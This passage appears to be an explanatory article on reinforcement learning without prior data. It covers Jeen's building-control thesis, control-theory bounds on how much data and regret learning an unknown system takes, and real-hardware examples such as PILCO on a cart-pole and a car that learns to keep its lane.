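# Zero-shot reinforcement learning without prior data, and its distance from real-world control

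## What does "zero-shot" mean when there is no prior data?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to control a system by acting on it and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. Zero-shot reinforcement learning deals with agents that face something they have not practised: a new goal, a system that behaves differently from the one they trained on, or a system they have never met. Most research in the area lets the agent learn in advance from a great deal of recorded data or from a simulator. In one chapter of his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) asked whether an agent can manage without either. His test case was the heating and cooling of buildings.

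Researchers use "zero-shot" in at least three ways, and an agent that qualifies under one definition can fail to qualify under the others. A household thermostat can illustrate the basic vocabulary needed to tell them apart.

### A thermostat that learns

Suppose a controller decides once an hour whether to run a house's electric heater. The controller is the agent, and the house, heater and weather are its environment. The state is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as the indoor and outdoor temperature, the hour of the day, and whether a window is open. Sensors usually capture only part of the state. The actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and the agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An ordinary thermostat is a rule-based controller with a fixed policy (on below 19 degrees, off above), whereas a learning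 agent changes its policy as it gains experience.

The reward expresses the aim as a number. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every hour the heater runs and 5 points for every hour the house spends below 19 degrees. It tries to maximise the sum over the whole run, and this is what makes the problem hard. A heater that starts at five in the morning costs points at once, and the benefit arrives only at seven, when the house would otherwise have been cold. In symbols, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return

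$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right],$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance events such as the weather.

Each step leaves behind a transition: the state, the action and the state that followed. "20 degrees indoors, 10 outdoors, heater off, then 19 indoors" is one transition. From a collection of them the agent can fit a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A crude dynamics model for the house would be

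$$T_{\text{next}} = T + a\,(T_{\text{out}} - T) + b\,u,$$

where $u$ is 1 if the heater runs and 0 if it does not, $a$ is the rate at which heat leaks out, and $b$ is the warming from one hour of heating. The transition above gives $a = 0.1$. It gives no information about $b$, because the heater was off. The agent has to switch the heater on to learn what it does, even if the house is already warm and the experiment wastes electricity. This is exploration: acting to gain information. Using what one has already learned to collect reward is exploitation, and at every step the agent must choose between the two. Control engineers have long done something similar under the name of system identification, in which they feed a system chosen inputs, measure the response and fit a dynamics model to the measurements.

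An agent with a dynamics model can plan. It compares several sequences of actions over the next few hours, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again an hour later. Engineers call this model-predictive control, and in reinforcement learning such agents are called model-based. Model-free agents don't use a dynamics model. They either adjust the policy directly from experience or learn to estimate how much future reward each action will bring and derive the policy from those estimates.

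### Simulate, pre-train, deploy

This kind of learning requires an enormous amount of experience. According to Jeen, the best-known model-free methods need around ten million steps in complex simulated environments, and billions for the hardest problems. A building controller that acts every ten minutes would take about 190 years to complete ten million steps.

Engineers usually get round this by simulating the environment, pre-training the agent in the simulation until its policy stops improving, and only then deploying it on the real system. The field's best-known successes, such as those in chess and Go, all relied on being able to generate experience easily. Researchers have taken the same approach to building control. Jeen cites Wei and colleagues (2017), whose agent cut the energy cost of a five-zone building by 35 per cent after training for eight years of simulated time, and Valladares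 and colleagues (2019), who used ten simulated years to save 5 per cent in a university classroom.

A video game is cheap to simulate because people wrote its rules. Simulating a building is more expensive. An expert can need months to configure EnergyPlus, the favoured program, to model a single building accurately, and must know the building's layout and thermal properties. Each new building needs its own model. Jeen makes the core assumption that accurate simulators cost too much for most real problems. He illustrates it with examples like this one but does not measure how often it holds.

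The alternative is to learn a simulator from records of the system, which requires that such records exist. One could install sensors in a central heating system, log the boiler's operation, the air temperature and the energy use for some time, and train a model on the logs. The model will be imperfect because a finite record cannot cover everything that may happen (logs from a mild winter contain no hard frost), and because training would yield only an approximation even with a complete record. Even small errors can be harmful, since an agent that trains for a long time in a faulty simulator adapts to the faults and may find ways of scoring well that do not work in the real system.

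### Three uses of one term

The broadest use of the term concerns transfer from one set of environments to another. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call a problem zero-shot when an agent trains in some environments and must then perform in others, without any further training or data from the new ones. Each environment has a context, which is a seed, label or list of parameters that fixes everything about it except the set of available actions. In medicine, each patient would be a context. The agent trains on one set of contexts, and its score is the average return on another. In Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, the standard protocol trains the agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and then scores it on the full range of levels. Jeen classifies such problems by what changes.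 A thermostat trained to hold a residential building at 22 degrees faces a new task if it must hold 18 instead, and new dynamics if it must hold 22 in an office block.

Kirk and colleagues do allow some adaptation. Their definition lets the policy depend on everything the agent has observed so far in the episode, which is one uninterrupted run from a starting state to an end. So the agent may notice in its first hours that the new building loses heat faster, and heat it more. They add that without some assumption about what the training and test environments share, it is easy to construct cases where generalisation is impossible.

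Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, hold the environment fixed and change only the reward. The agent first receives reward-free transitions from that environment. Once a reward is specified, it must immediately return a good policy using only elementary computations, with no further learning or planning. In principle, one could list every possible reward to some precision and work out a policy for each beforehand, but it is difficult to do this compactly. On simulated benchmark tasks, given a good set of transitions, their best method reached 85 per cent of the performance of an ordinary agent trained with the reward. An agent pre-trained this way is also known as a behaviour foundation model. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses "zero-shot" for agents that have no access during training to the rewards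 on which they will be tested.

In the building chapter of his thesis, Jeen uses "zero-shot" in yet another sense. His agent controls a building's heating, ventilation and cooling for a year in ten-minute steps, starting with no simulation of the building and no data from it. During the first three hours (18 steps), called the commissioning period, the agent explores and its performance is not scored. After that its performance is scored, but it continues to record transitions and may update itself once a day.

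For the household thermostat, the three problems would look like this:

| Use of "zero-shot" | Before switch-on | New at switch-on | After switch-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (Kirk and colleagues) | Practice in other houses or in a simulator | The house, or the target temperature | Adjustment within the run, but no practice |
| Any reward (Touati and colleagues) | Reward-free recordings from this same house | The target temperature | Neither learning nor planning |
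| No prior data (Jeen) | No recordings from this house and no simulator of it | The house | Three unscored hours, then scored control with daily learning |

An agent of the last kind probably fails the test that Kirk and colleagues set, though there is a case that it passes. They accept any rule that turns the history of an episode into an action, and a learning program, including its daily retraining, is such a rule. If the whole year counts as one episode, the agent has only adapted within it, after a training phase of length zero. But their objective is the return over the test episode, and the three free hours of commissioning at the start amount to practice. They also mention online training in the test environment as one way of relaxing the zero-shot condition, which suggests that the daily updates do not meet it either. Elsewhere in the thesis, Jeen explains the term as "zero practice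 shots", which his building agent does not satisfy. In its case, "zero" describes the amount of pre-training.

The agent also falls outside Touati and colleagues' definition. Its reward is fixed from the start, and PEARL, the method Jeen built for the task, plans before every action, which that definition rules out. By contrast, an agent that can handle any reward in a building needs a large stock of transitions from that building, which Jeen withholds.

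As in textbook reinforcement learning, the agent in this setting starts with no data. But the textbook agent can fail for millions of steps before anyone judges it, while the building agent has 18 steps. "No-prior-data" is a plainer name for the setting than "zero-shot". Prior data are transitions from the target environment, or from a simulator of it, that are available before the agent is switched on. Without them, the agent does all its learning after it is switched on.

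### Why an agent might have to start this way

Jeen arrives at the setting through an account of what real problems are like. He names three constraints.

The data quality constraint is that real datasets are small and homogeneous. They are produced by an existing controller, which was designed to do its task rather than to collect varied data. A thermostat that keeps a house at 20 degrees all winter produces thousands of nearly identical transitions and none that show how the house behaves at 12. The observability constraint is that the agent rarely observes the full state, because it has a limited number of sensors, the physics may change between recording and use, and some rewards arrive long after the action that earned them. The data availability constraint is that there may be no training data in advance.

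He addresses these constraints one at a time, in separate chapters, and argues only that agents can solve unseen tasks under one or another of them. The thesis does not describe a single agent that can handle all of them together.

He gives two reasons for the data availability constraint. Many real problems do not reduce to a neat set of general equations, so nobody can simulate them perfectly, and many have no existing control system from which to extract logs. His example is an agent learning golf. A perfect simulator of the physics of golf would be impractically expensive, if it is possible at all, and there are no logs to use instead because nobody records the people who play.

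Both reasons apply to golf, but the first applies to buildings much better than the second. According to Jeen, rule-based controllers already run most heating and cooling systems. These controllers may not keep useful logs, but an owner could install sensors and wait, as Jeen imagines for a central heating system. So in many buildings, collecting data seems to require only money and time, and the owner could log data for a season before installing an agent. Avoiding that expense and delay is still a reason to want an agent that can start at once, especially for someone who hopes to install it in thousands of buildings, but it is a weaker reason than data being impossible to collect.

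Jeen opens the building chapter by conceding that most real-world settings are "likely too complex" to expect to deploy an agent safely without pre-training. He suggests that emission-efficient control of heating and cooling may be simple enough to be an exception.

He asserts this without proving it. He cites his review of methods for coping with changed dynamics, which describes techniques and their drawbacks but includes no measure of complexity, no threshold above which deployment becomes unsafe, and no argument that most settings exceed one. Elsewhere he observes that free trial and error could harm a patient, damage industrial plant or endanger road users. This is plausible, but it concerns the harm a mistake could do more than complexity. Even a simple system can be dangerous, such as a single valve that can flood a cellar, and a very complex video game can be harmless. Kirk and colleagues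 make a similar judgement, writing that current algorithms are not efficient or safe enough to train from scratch in the real world. They too offer it as motivation for their subject, and they were judging the algorithms of 2021. The claim is a reasonable working assumption on which people in the field seem to agree, while the exception for buildings is a hedged conjecture.

### What "no prior data" still allows

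In places Jeen describes the same experiment as control with "no prior knowledge", which is too strong. His agent starts without prior data but with a good deal of prior knowledge, meaning anything else that people supply in advance.

The agent already has the reward function, a formula that combines emissions with a penalty for uncomfortable temperatures. While planning, it can compute the reward of any future that its dynamics model predicts, so it only has to learn how the building responds. In many other problems, the agent would also have to learn the reward from examples or from people's judgements.

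The agent also has limits on its actions. The simulated buildings in the experiments clip every command to a lower and an upper bound, and someone who knew something about the equipment had to choose those bounds. Someone with similar knowledge also had to choose the sensors, which give the agent between 37 and 59 measurements, depending on the building, including temperatures, humidities and pressures. Jeen says the approach could scale to any building if enough sensors are installed, but deciding how many are enough requires some idea of which measurements matter.

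The choice of model type can also build in a lot of unstated knowledge. The formula for the house assumes that heat loss is proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, and that an hour of heating always has the same effect. If this is right and the thermometers are exact, two transitions are enough to determine both unknown numbers, one with the heater off and one with it on. If it is wrong, for instance because the afternoon sun warms the room through a south window, no amount of data will correct the formula. PEARL uses a group of neural networks, which assume far less about the building but generally need more data.

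Finally, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed while the agent learns, such as how many steps ahead it plans. Jeen took PEARL's planning settings from earlier published systems. These settings carry over experience from other problems, which is compatible with having no prior data. Tuning them through trial runs on the target building would not be, because those runs would produce data from it.

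Prior knowledge is not always easy to separate from prior data. The closest predecessor that Jeen identifies is an agent that Lazic and colleagues built in 2018 to cool a data centre. It too learned from about three hours of its own exploration, but within a safe operating range informed by historical data. The agent never trained on those records, so in the narrow sense it had no prior data. An installation without records would need another way to set its safe range.

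## How much must an agent learn before it can control an unfamiliar system?

The time an agent without prior data needs to learn how its environment responds depends on how many unknown numbers describe the environment and how much the agent learns about them from each action. Control theorists have studied both factors most thoroughly for linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input (their word for the action).

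### The first action is a guess

The simplest example has one state variable and one input:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t.$$

Let $x$ be the tilt of a balancing robot and $u$ the current to its motor. The agent wants to bring $x$ to zero. It knows that $a = 1.2$, so the tilt grows by a fifth at each step if the motor is off, and that $b$ is either 1 or −1, because the motor may be wired backwards. With the tilt at 1, the right first action is −1.2 if $b = 1$ and +1.2 if $b = −1$, and the wrong choice leaves the tilt at 2.4. The agent can't tell which case it is in before the motor first runs, so no policy can be right for both.

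This is a small case of the reasoning behind the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning rule outperforms another on average over all possible environments. If a first push helps with one wiring, it does at least as much harm with the other. But the argument only holds for the first step. If the agent tries $u = 0.1$, the tilt becomes 1.3 or 1.1, and the agent knows the sign of $b$. It then applies −1.56 from 1.3 or +1.32 from 1.1, which brings the tilt to zero. This works because the agent assumes that the response is linear and that the wiring stays the same. If the wiring could change at every step, no number of probes would help.

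The example also shows why an agent must look ahead to learn. Suppose it gives the two signs equal odds and minimises the expected squared tilt one step later. That quantity is $1.44 + u^2$, so the agent does nothing and learns nothing about the sign. It then faces the same choice with a larger tilt, and after ten steps the tilt is above 6. An agent that plans two steps ahead would accept the slightly larger expected squared tilt from a probe because the probe lets it choose the second action correctly.

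The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this problem "dual control" in 1960–61 because every action both steers the system and gathers information about it. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) distinguishes it from ordinary adaptive control, which learns from past observations but does not plan for what it will learn from future ones. An agent could in principle solve the problem exactly by adding its beliefs about $a$ and $b$ to the system's state and planning over the combination, but there are far too many possible beliefs, so engineers approximate. Implicit dual controllers, such as those in *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), approximately solve the full planning problem. Explicit ones, which *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes, add a probing signal to an ordinary controller.

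The unknown sign of the input's effect was an obstacle in control theory for years. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts that Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every linear system with one input and one output without knowing this sign, and that Nussbaum proved him wrong. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives the solution for a single state variable that changes continuously. The controller applies $u = N(k)\,x$, where $k$ grows at the rate $x^2$ and $N(k) = k\sin\sqrt{k}$. While $x$ is away from zero, $k$ keeps growing, and $N$ swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. Eventually $N$ has the right sign and is large enough that $x$ shrinks to zero and $k$ settles. The guarantee covers only where $x$ ends up, and the controller pushes $x$ away from zero while $N$ has the wrong sign.

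### Counting transitions

With $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, the model becomes $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ contain $n(n+m)$ unknown numbers. Each noise-free transition gives $n$ equations, so the agent needs at least $n+m$ transitions to determine the whole model. In the house example, $n = m = 1$, so the agent needed two transitions, one with the heater on and one with it off.

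Those transitions must be informative, meaning that no state-input pair is a weighted sum of earlier pairs. An agent that always follows the same linear policy, $u = Kx$, never gathers enough of them because the state determines its input, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

*Beyond Persistent Excitation* (2021) proves that an agent can reach the minimum number of transitions if it chooses each input based on the data so far. The usual alternative, fixing in advance a sequence of inputs varied enough for any system of the given size, takes at least $mn$ more transitions. For ten state variables and three inputs, the first method takes 13 transitions and the second at least 43. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) describes a procedure for choosing inputs based on the data so far. At each step the agent checks whether the current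 state is a weighted sum of earlier states. If it isn't, any input will give new information. If it is, the agent looks for a weighted sum of the state and input variables that involves at least one input and has equalled zero in all the data so far, then picks an input that makes the sum non-zero. It stops when it can find no such sum.

The count is much higher without a formula such as the linear one. Suppose the agent divides indoor and outdoor temperature into ten bands each and treats every combination of bands and hour of the day as a separate state. With the heater on or off, that makes 4,800 pairs of state and action. The agent has to try every pair that could matter at least once, because an untried action may be the best one. Trying all 4,800 at one action an hour would take 200 days with no repeats, and the agent can't control the weather to reach the states it needs. If outcomes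 are partly random, it must try each pair many times.

Knowing some of the physics reduces the data an agent needs. For example, if ten rooms in a row each have their own heater and the outdoor temperature is constant, a general linear model has 20 unknown numbers for each room, so the agent needs 20 transitions. If the agent knows that each room exchanges heat only with its neighbours and the outdoors, each room has at most four unknowns (the exchange with either neighbour, the loss to the outdoors and the strength of the heater), and four well-chosen transitions are enough for the whole row. If the agent knows only that each room depends on a few others, it needs more data to find out which ones, though usually still less than for the general model.

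The agent may not need to learn the whole model either. Some of a system's movements die away on their own, and a controller that only has to keep the system stable can ignore them. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2024) uses this to stabilise a noisy system in one uninterrupted run by identifying only the directions in which it is unstable. In *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025), the number of samples grows roughly with $\ell^2 m + n$ instead of $n^2 m$. For $n = 100$ state variables, $\ell = 2$ unstable directions and $m = 1$ input, these expressions come to 104 and 10,000, before constants and logarithms. However, the method draws some of its samples from the "adjoint" system, a mathematical counterpart in which $A$ is transposed, and it is not obvious how an agent on real equipment would get those.

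### Noise, hidden state and weak links

When measurements are noisy, the tiny probe that revealed the robot's wiring no longer works, because random disturbances mask the response. If the noise has size $\sigma$ and the agent repeats a probe of size $u$ for $N$ steps, its error in estimating $b$ is about $\sigma/(u\sqrt{N})$. Halving either the probe size or the acceptable error therefore requires four times as many steps.

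Carruth (2023), in *A Bounded Regret Strategy for Linear Dynamics with Unknown Control*, shows how an agent can choose its probes when $b$ may have any size and either sign. The system changes continuously, $a$ is known, and the cost is the integral of the squared state plus the squared input over a fixed time. If $a$ is large, so that the state grows quickly, the agent first tests whether $b$ is huge. If it isn't, the agent applies a series of very short pushes, each about 2.7 times as strong as the one before, until the state moves noticeably. It then knows the approximate size of $b$ and can steer. If many pushes have no effect, it concludes that $b$ is too small to be useful and leaves the input at zero. The agent can use strong pushes because a push of size $1/\sqrt{\Delta t}$ that lasts for a time $\Delta t$ adds 1 to the cost, however short it is. The expected cost stays within a constant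 factor of that of an opponent who knew $b$, provided the starting point isn't too close to zero. Carruth doesn't give the value of the constant. For the opposite case, with $b$ known and $a$ completely unknown, Fefferman and Rowley (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, achieve worst-case performance arbitrarily close to the best possible.

Noise helps the agent estimate $A$ by moving the state around. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) examines a standard bound on how much data a least-squares fit needs. When disturbances of equal strength reach every state variable directly, the size of the noise cancels out of the bound, because larger disturbances blur each measurement but also spread the states over a wider range. The number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with $n$.

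The picture changes when the inputs and disturbances reach some variables only through others. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, construct a chain in which the input moves the last variable, that one moves its neighbour at the next step, and so on up to the first, which the agent has to stabilise. Each link passes on only a fraction $\mu$ of the movement. Two versions of the chain differ in a single sign at the final link, and a controller that stabilises one fails on the other. So the agent again has to find out one sign, but its push has almost vanished by the time it gets there. To stabilise every system of this class with failure probability at most $\delta$, an agent needs at least

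$$N \ge \frac{(1-\mu)^2}{2\,\sigma_u^2\,\mu^{2\kappa}}\,\ln\frac{1}{3\delta}$$

samples, where $\sigma_u^2$ caps the average squared input and $\kappa$, the controllability index, is the number of steps the inputs need to influence every state variable. With $\mu = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and inputs of average size 1, this comes to 4 samples for $\kappa = 2$ and about 250,000 for $\kappa = 10$. Pushing ten times as hard would cut the number by a factor of 100, if the equipment allowed it.

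The number of state variables matters much less by itself. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the data requirement is at most exponential in $\kappa$, so a large system with inputs in many places can still be easy to learn. Their hard example relied on noise that reached only one variable, and they left open whether noise in every variable would remove the difficulty. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that some systems remain hard even then. Noise in every variable makes these systems easy to identify, but stabilising them still takes a number of samples exponential in $n$. Presumably the controller needs a far more accurate model than is needed to pass an ordinary test of identification.

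If the sensors measure only part of the state, the agent needs sequences of past inputs and measurements rather than single transitions. *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (2024) gives a procedure that keeps the experiment needed to identify a linear system as short as possible. The required length depends on the unknown system, so the agent can't know it until the experiment ends. For nonlinear systems, there is no general figure for how much data is needed, because that depends on how much the chosen type of model assumes.

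### The price of learning on the job

So far the agent has collected data without regard to cost. When the cost of every step counts, control theorists measure the agent's regret, its total cost over $T$ steps minus what the best policy for that system would have incurred. Their standard test problem is the linear quadratic regulator, in which a linear system is subject to random disturbances and the cost at each step is a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables and inputs.

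Many results on this problem assume that the agent already has a stabilising controller, a rule $u = K_0x$ that may perform badly but keeps the state from growing without limit. This is prior knowledge, and for some systems it is a strong assumption. Other systems are stable without any control, so $K_0 = 0$ is enough. For example, the house in the earlier example keeps 90 per cent of its excess warmth each hour, so it drifts towards the outdoor temperature when left alone.

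Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, make this assumption and find that the best achievable regret grows as $m\sqrt{nT}$, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the system. If the run is four times as long, the average regret per step is therefore half as large.

The square root comes from a conflict between control and learning. Suppose the agent has settled on $u = -x$ for a system with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$. The state then follows $x_{t+1} = 0.2x_t$ plus noise. A system with $a = 1.7$ and $b = 1.5$ would behave identically under that policy, although its best policy is different. To tell the two systems apart, the agent has to depart from the policy it believes to be best. If it adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its inputs, the noise adds about $T\sigma^2$ to the performance loss over the run, and the remaining errors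 in its model add about $1/\sigma^2$. The sum is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it is about $2\sqrt{T}$. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm refits the model at intervals that double in length, acts as if the latest estimate were correct, and adds less and less noise.

In *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) study nonlinear systems whose behaviour depends smoothly on unknown parameters. If the best policy keeps the system moving in ways that reveal those parameters, regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$; otherwise, they too obtain growth with the square root of $T$. For a million steps, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14.

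Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, drop the assumption that the agent starts with a stabilising controller. Their agent has a single run, with no simulator or resets, and an adversary may choose the disturbances and costs. The agent knows in advance how strongly $A$ and $B$ can act, how large the disturbances can be, and how many steps the inputs need to reach every state variable. Chen and Hazan combine these limits with the numbers of state variables and inputs into one measure of system size, $L$. The regret is at most the sum of two terms. The first, $2^{O(L\log L)}$, comes from the start of the run and doesn't depend on $T$. The second grows as $\sqrt{T}$ for strongly convex costs, such as quadratic ones, or as $T^{2/3}$ for convex costs in general. An earlier method by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári also needed no stabilising controller, but it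 could take exponential computing time.

The start-up phase is short, taking $m(k+1)+1$ steps, or 13 for a system with $m = 2$ inputs and $k = 5$. The agent applies a pulse to one input, holds all inputs at zero for $k$ steps while it observes the response, then does the same with the next input. Each pulse must be many times larger than the last so that its effect stands out from the disturbances and the lingering effects of earlier pulses. By the end, the agent can calculate a stabilising controller, but the state may be exponentially large, and the agent must reduce it before it can control the system well.

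Chen and Hazan prove that no algorithm can avoid the start-up cost on every system. For each algorithm, there is a system on which the cost is at least $2^{\Omega(L)}$, even without noise and even when the agent can push every state variable directly. The system is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + u_t$, with $A$ drawn at random. An agent that knew $A$ could cancel the motion at once by applying $u_t = -Ax_t$. Without knowing $A$, the agent learns how it acts in at most two new directions per step, while the part of the state in unexplored directions at least doubles in squared length. With 160 state variables, the proof's formula gives a squared length above 500,000 after 20 steps. The agent therefore needs only a modest number of transitions, but if the system is unstable, the cost can grow exponentially while the agent collects them. Chen and Hazan left open whether an algorithm could match their regret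 without exponentially large inputs.

Regret can be high even with a stabilising controller. Tsiamis and colleagues show that in the linear quadratic problem the factor in front of $\sqrt{T}$ can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. The cause is the opposite of that in the fading chain. In a chain of integrators, where each variable accumulates the one before it, a small exploratory push builds up into a large movement further along. Their matching upper bound on regret assumes an initial stabilising controller. Their stabilisation results need no such controller, but assume that the system does not explode on its own.

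*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) shows that low regret is possible on at least one system that the usual stabilisation assumption excludes. It assumes that $A$ and $B$ are known, so it does not remove Chen and Hazan's start-up cost.

### Why models and deliberate experiments save data

Every agent discussed so far fits a dynamics model. The linear quadratic problem shows why model-free agents, which estimate long-run cost directly, usually need more data. With ten state variables and three inputs, the long-run cost of each action under a given policy is a formula with 91 unknown coefficients, one for each square or pairwise product of the 13 variables. Each transition supplies one equation. The dynamics model has more unknowns, 130, but each transition supplies ten equations, so 13 transitions are enough. The 91 coefficients also describe only one policy, so the agent has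 to solve for them again whenever it improves its policy, though it can reuse old transitions. The dynamics model remains valid when the policy changes.

The advantage depends on the dynamics being simple enough to learn. A thermostat rule has one number to tune, the temperature at which the heater comes on. An agent might find a good value by trial and error, even in a building whose heat flows would take months to model.

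How the agent chooses its experiments also matters. Suppose a corridor has ten doors, each with two buttons, and a wrong button sends the agent back to the start. An agent that presses buttons at random gets through on one attempt in 1,024, while one that remembers its mistakes makes at most ten. Simchowitz and Foster note that random exploration can take exponentially long in environments made up of separate states, yet their own algorithm explores at random and achieves the best possible rate. This works because their system is linear, so random pushes in every direction eventually reveal each effect, and what the agent learns from small movements also holds for large ones.

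But rates leave out constant factors, which matter a great deal when an agent has only a short time to explore. In a simulated linear problem lasting 100 steps, *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compared an agent that did not explore deliberately, one that added random noise, and one that aimed its exploration at the parameters that mattered most for control. The random explorer performed slightly better once exploration was over, but it had incurred too much cost while exploring, and the targeted agent had the lowest total cost. In a similar simulation in *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem* (2019), the agent stopped exploring after about 20 steps. Jeen's PEARL also explores deliberately during its commissioning period, by heading for states where its predictions are least certain.

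### Low regret can still be dangerous

These bounds measure data or lost reward, and an agent can satisfy them while doing great harm. The stabilisation results of Tsiamis and colleagues limit exploration only by capping the average energy of the inputs. Regret includes the losses from exploration, but it is a sum, so a long period of good control can make up for a terrible first hour. The largest pushes in Carruth's strategy, and the largest kicks in Chen and Hazan's, may exceed what a real motor or heater can deliver, or may drive the system into states that would destroy the equipment. A quadratic cost also has no value that represents broken equipment, whereas an agent whose boiler has burst cannot make up the loss through later good control.

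Safety needs its own conditions, such as limits that the state must never cross. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) combines safety with a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) adds safety to dual control, where the agent must judge whether an exploratory action is safe before it knows exactly how the system will respond.

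## What have agents learned on real equipment from nothing?

Most results so far concern linear systems on paper or in simulation. Researchers have also let agents learn on real machines, starting from random actions, without earlier data from the machine or practice in a simulator of it. The machines include a pole on a cart, a small car, several four-legged robots and the cooling equipment of a Google data centre. In every case people supplied prior knowledge, such as the reward and the limits on the actions, and in several cases someone stood by to catch the machine or put it back.

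### A pole on a cart

A pole hangs from a cart that runs along a short track. The agent can only push the cart left or right, and it has to swing the pole up and balance it in the middle of the track. It may have to rock the cart back and forth before the pole swings high enough. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) describes the state with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is one number, the horizontal force.

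*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes an agent called PILCO that learned this on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience over a handful of trials. PILCO starts by pushing the cart at random and recording what happens. It fits a dynamics model to the record, improves its policy using only the model, tries the new policy on the cart, adds the new transitions to the record and repeats.

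Random pushes rarely lift the pole very far, so the early data contain almost no states near the upright position. The agent has to plan through states it has never visited, where any dynamics model's predictions are guesses. PILCO handles this with a Gaussian process, a type of model that attaches a margin of error to every prediction.

A Gaussian process doesn't have a fixed formula like the linear one for the house. It assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes, and it measures the similarity of two situations $z$ and $z'$, each consisting of a state and an action, by

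$$k(z,z')=\sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\frac{(z_i-z_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\ell_i$ sets how far apart two values of variable $i$ can be before experience at one is of little use for predicting what happens at the other, and $\sigma_f$ sets the typical size of the changes in state. PILCO estimates both from its data, then predicts the next change in each state variable as a weighted sum of the changes it has observed.

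Suppose the agent has observed one transition, measured exactly, in which a variable rose by 1, and that $\sigma_f$ and the length scale are both 1. Half a unit away from that situation, the model predicts a rise of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47. Three units away, it predicts a rise of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1, the same standard deviation as before the agent had any data.

To evaluate a policy, PILCO predicts the probability distribution of the state one step ahead, feeds that distribution back into the model, and repeats this until the end of the trial. The exact distributions are too complicated to calculate, so at each step it substitutes a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and variance. It then calculates the expected cost of the whole trial and which way to adjust each policy parameter to lower it.

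The margins of error are essential. When Deisenroth and colleagues tested the same agent on a simulated cart, it learned to swing the pole up in 94.52 per cent of cases with them and in none without them. A model without margins of error makes confident but essentially arbitrary predictions beyond its data, which give the agent no useful direction for changing its policy. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) compared PILCO with another model-based method, Black-DROPS, on this task. PILCO found a working policy after about 16 seconds of interaction, while Black-DROPS took about 20 seconds but ended up with better policies.

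PILCO also learned to stack foam blocks with a robot arm that cost about $370. The arm had no joint position sensors and was so loose that a tap on the base made the gripper swing in a circle with a radius of about 2 centimetres. A depth camera measured the 3D position of the block in the gripper, and the agent set four of the arm's motors twice a second. The agent learned a separate policy for each of five blocks, in 230 seconds altogether. Ten five-second trials, or about 100 transitions, were generally enough for each block.

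These systems are small. The largest that Deisenroth and colleagues tried was a unicycle with 12 state variables, and only in simulation. PILCO also relies on repeated trials from roughly the same starting state, which is easy to arrange for a cart but not for a building, where the weather never repeats exactly. Its measure of similarity assumes that outcomes change smoothly, so it is probably less suitable for a robot whose feet strike the ground.

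### A car on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a model-free agent to keep a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The agent received the image from a single camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed.

The agent had two neural networks. One estimated how much future reward an action would bring. The other was the policy, which the agent adjusted towards actions with higher estimates. It explored by adding random noise to its actions. More noise would have let it experience a wider range of situations but made the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so Kendall and colleagues had to compromise.

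The safety driver took over whenever the car left the lane and could not recover. This ended the attempt, and the driver then returned the car to the centre of the lane. The reward was forward speed, so the total reward for an attempt was roughly the distance the car had covered before the driver intervened. Besides keeping the car safe, the interventions gave the agent its only evidence that leaving the lane was bad.

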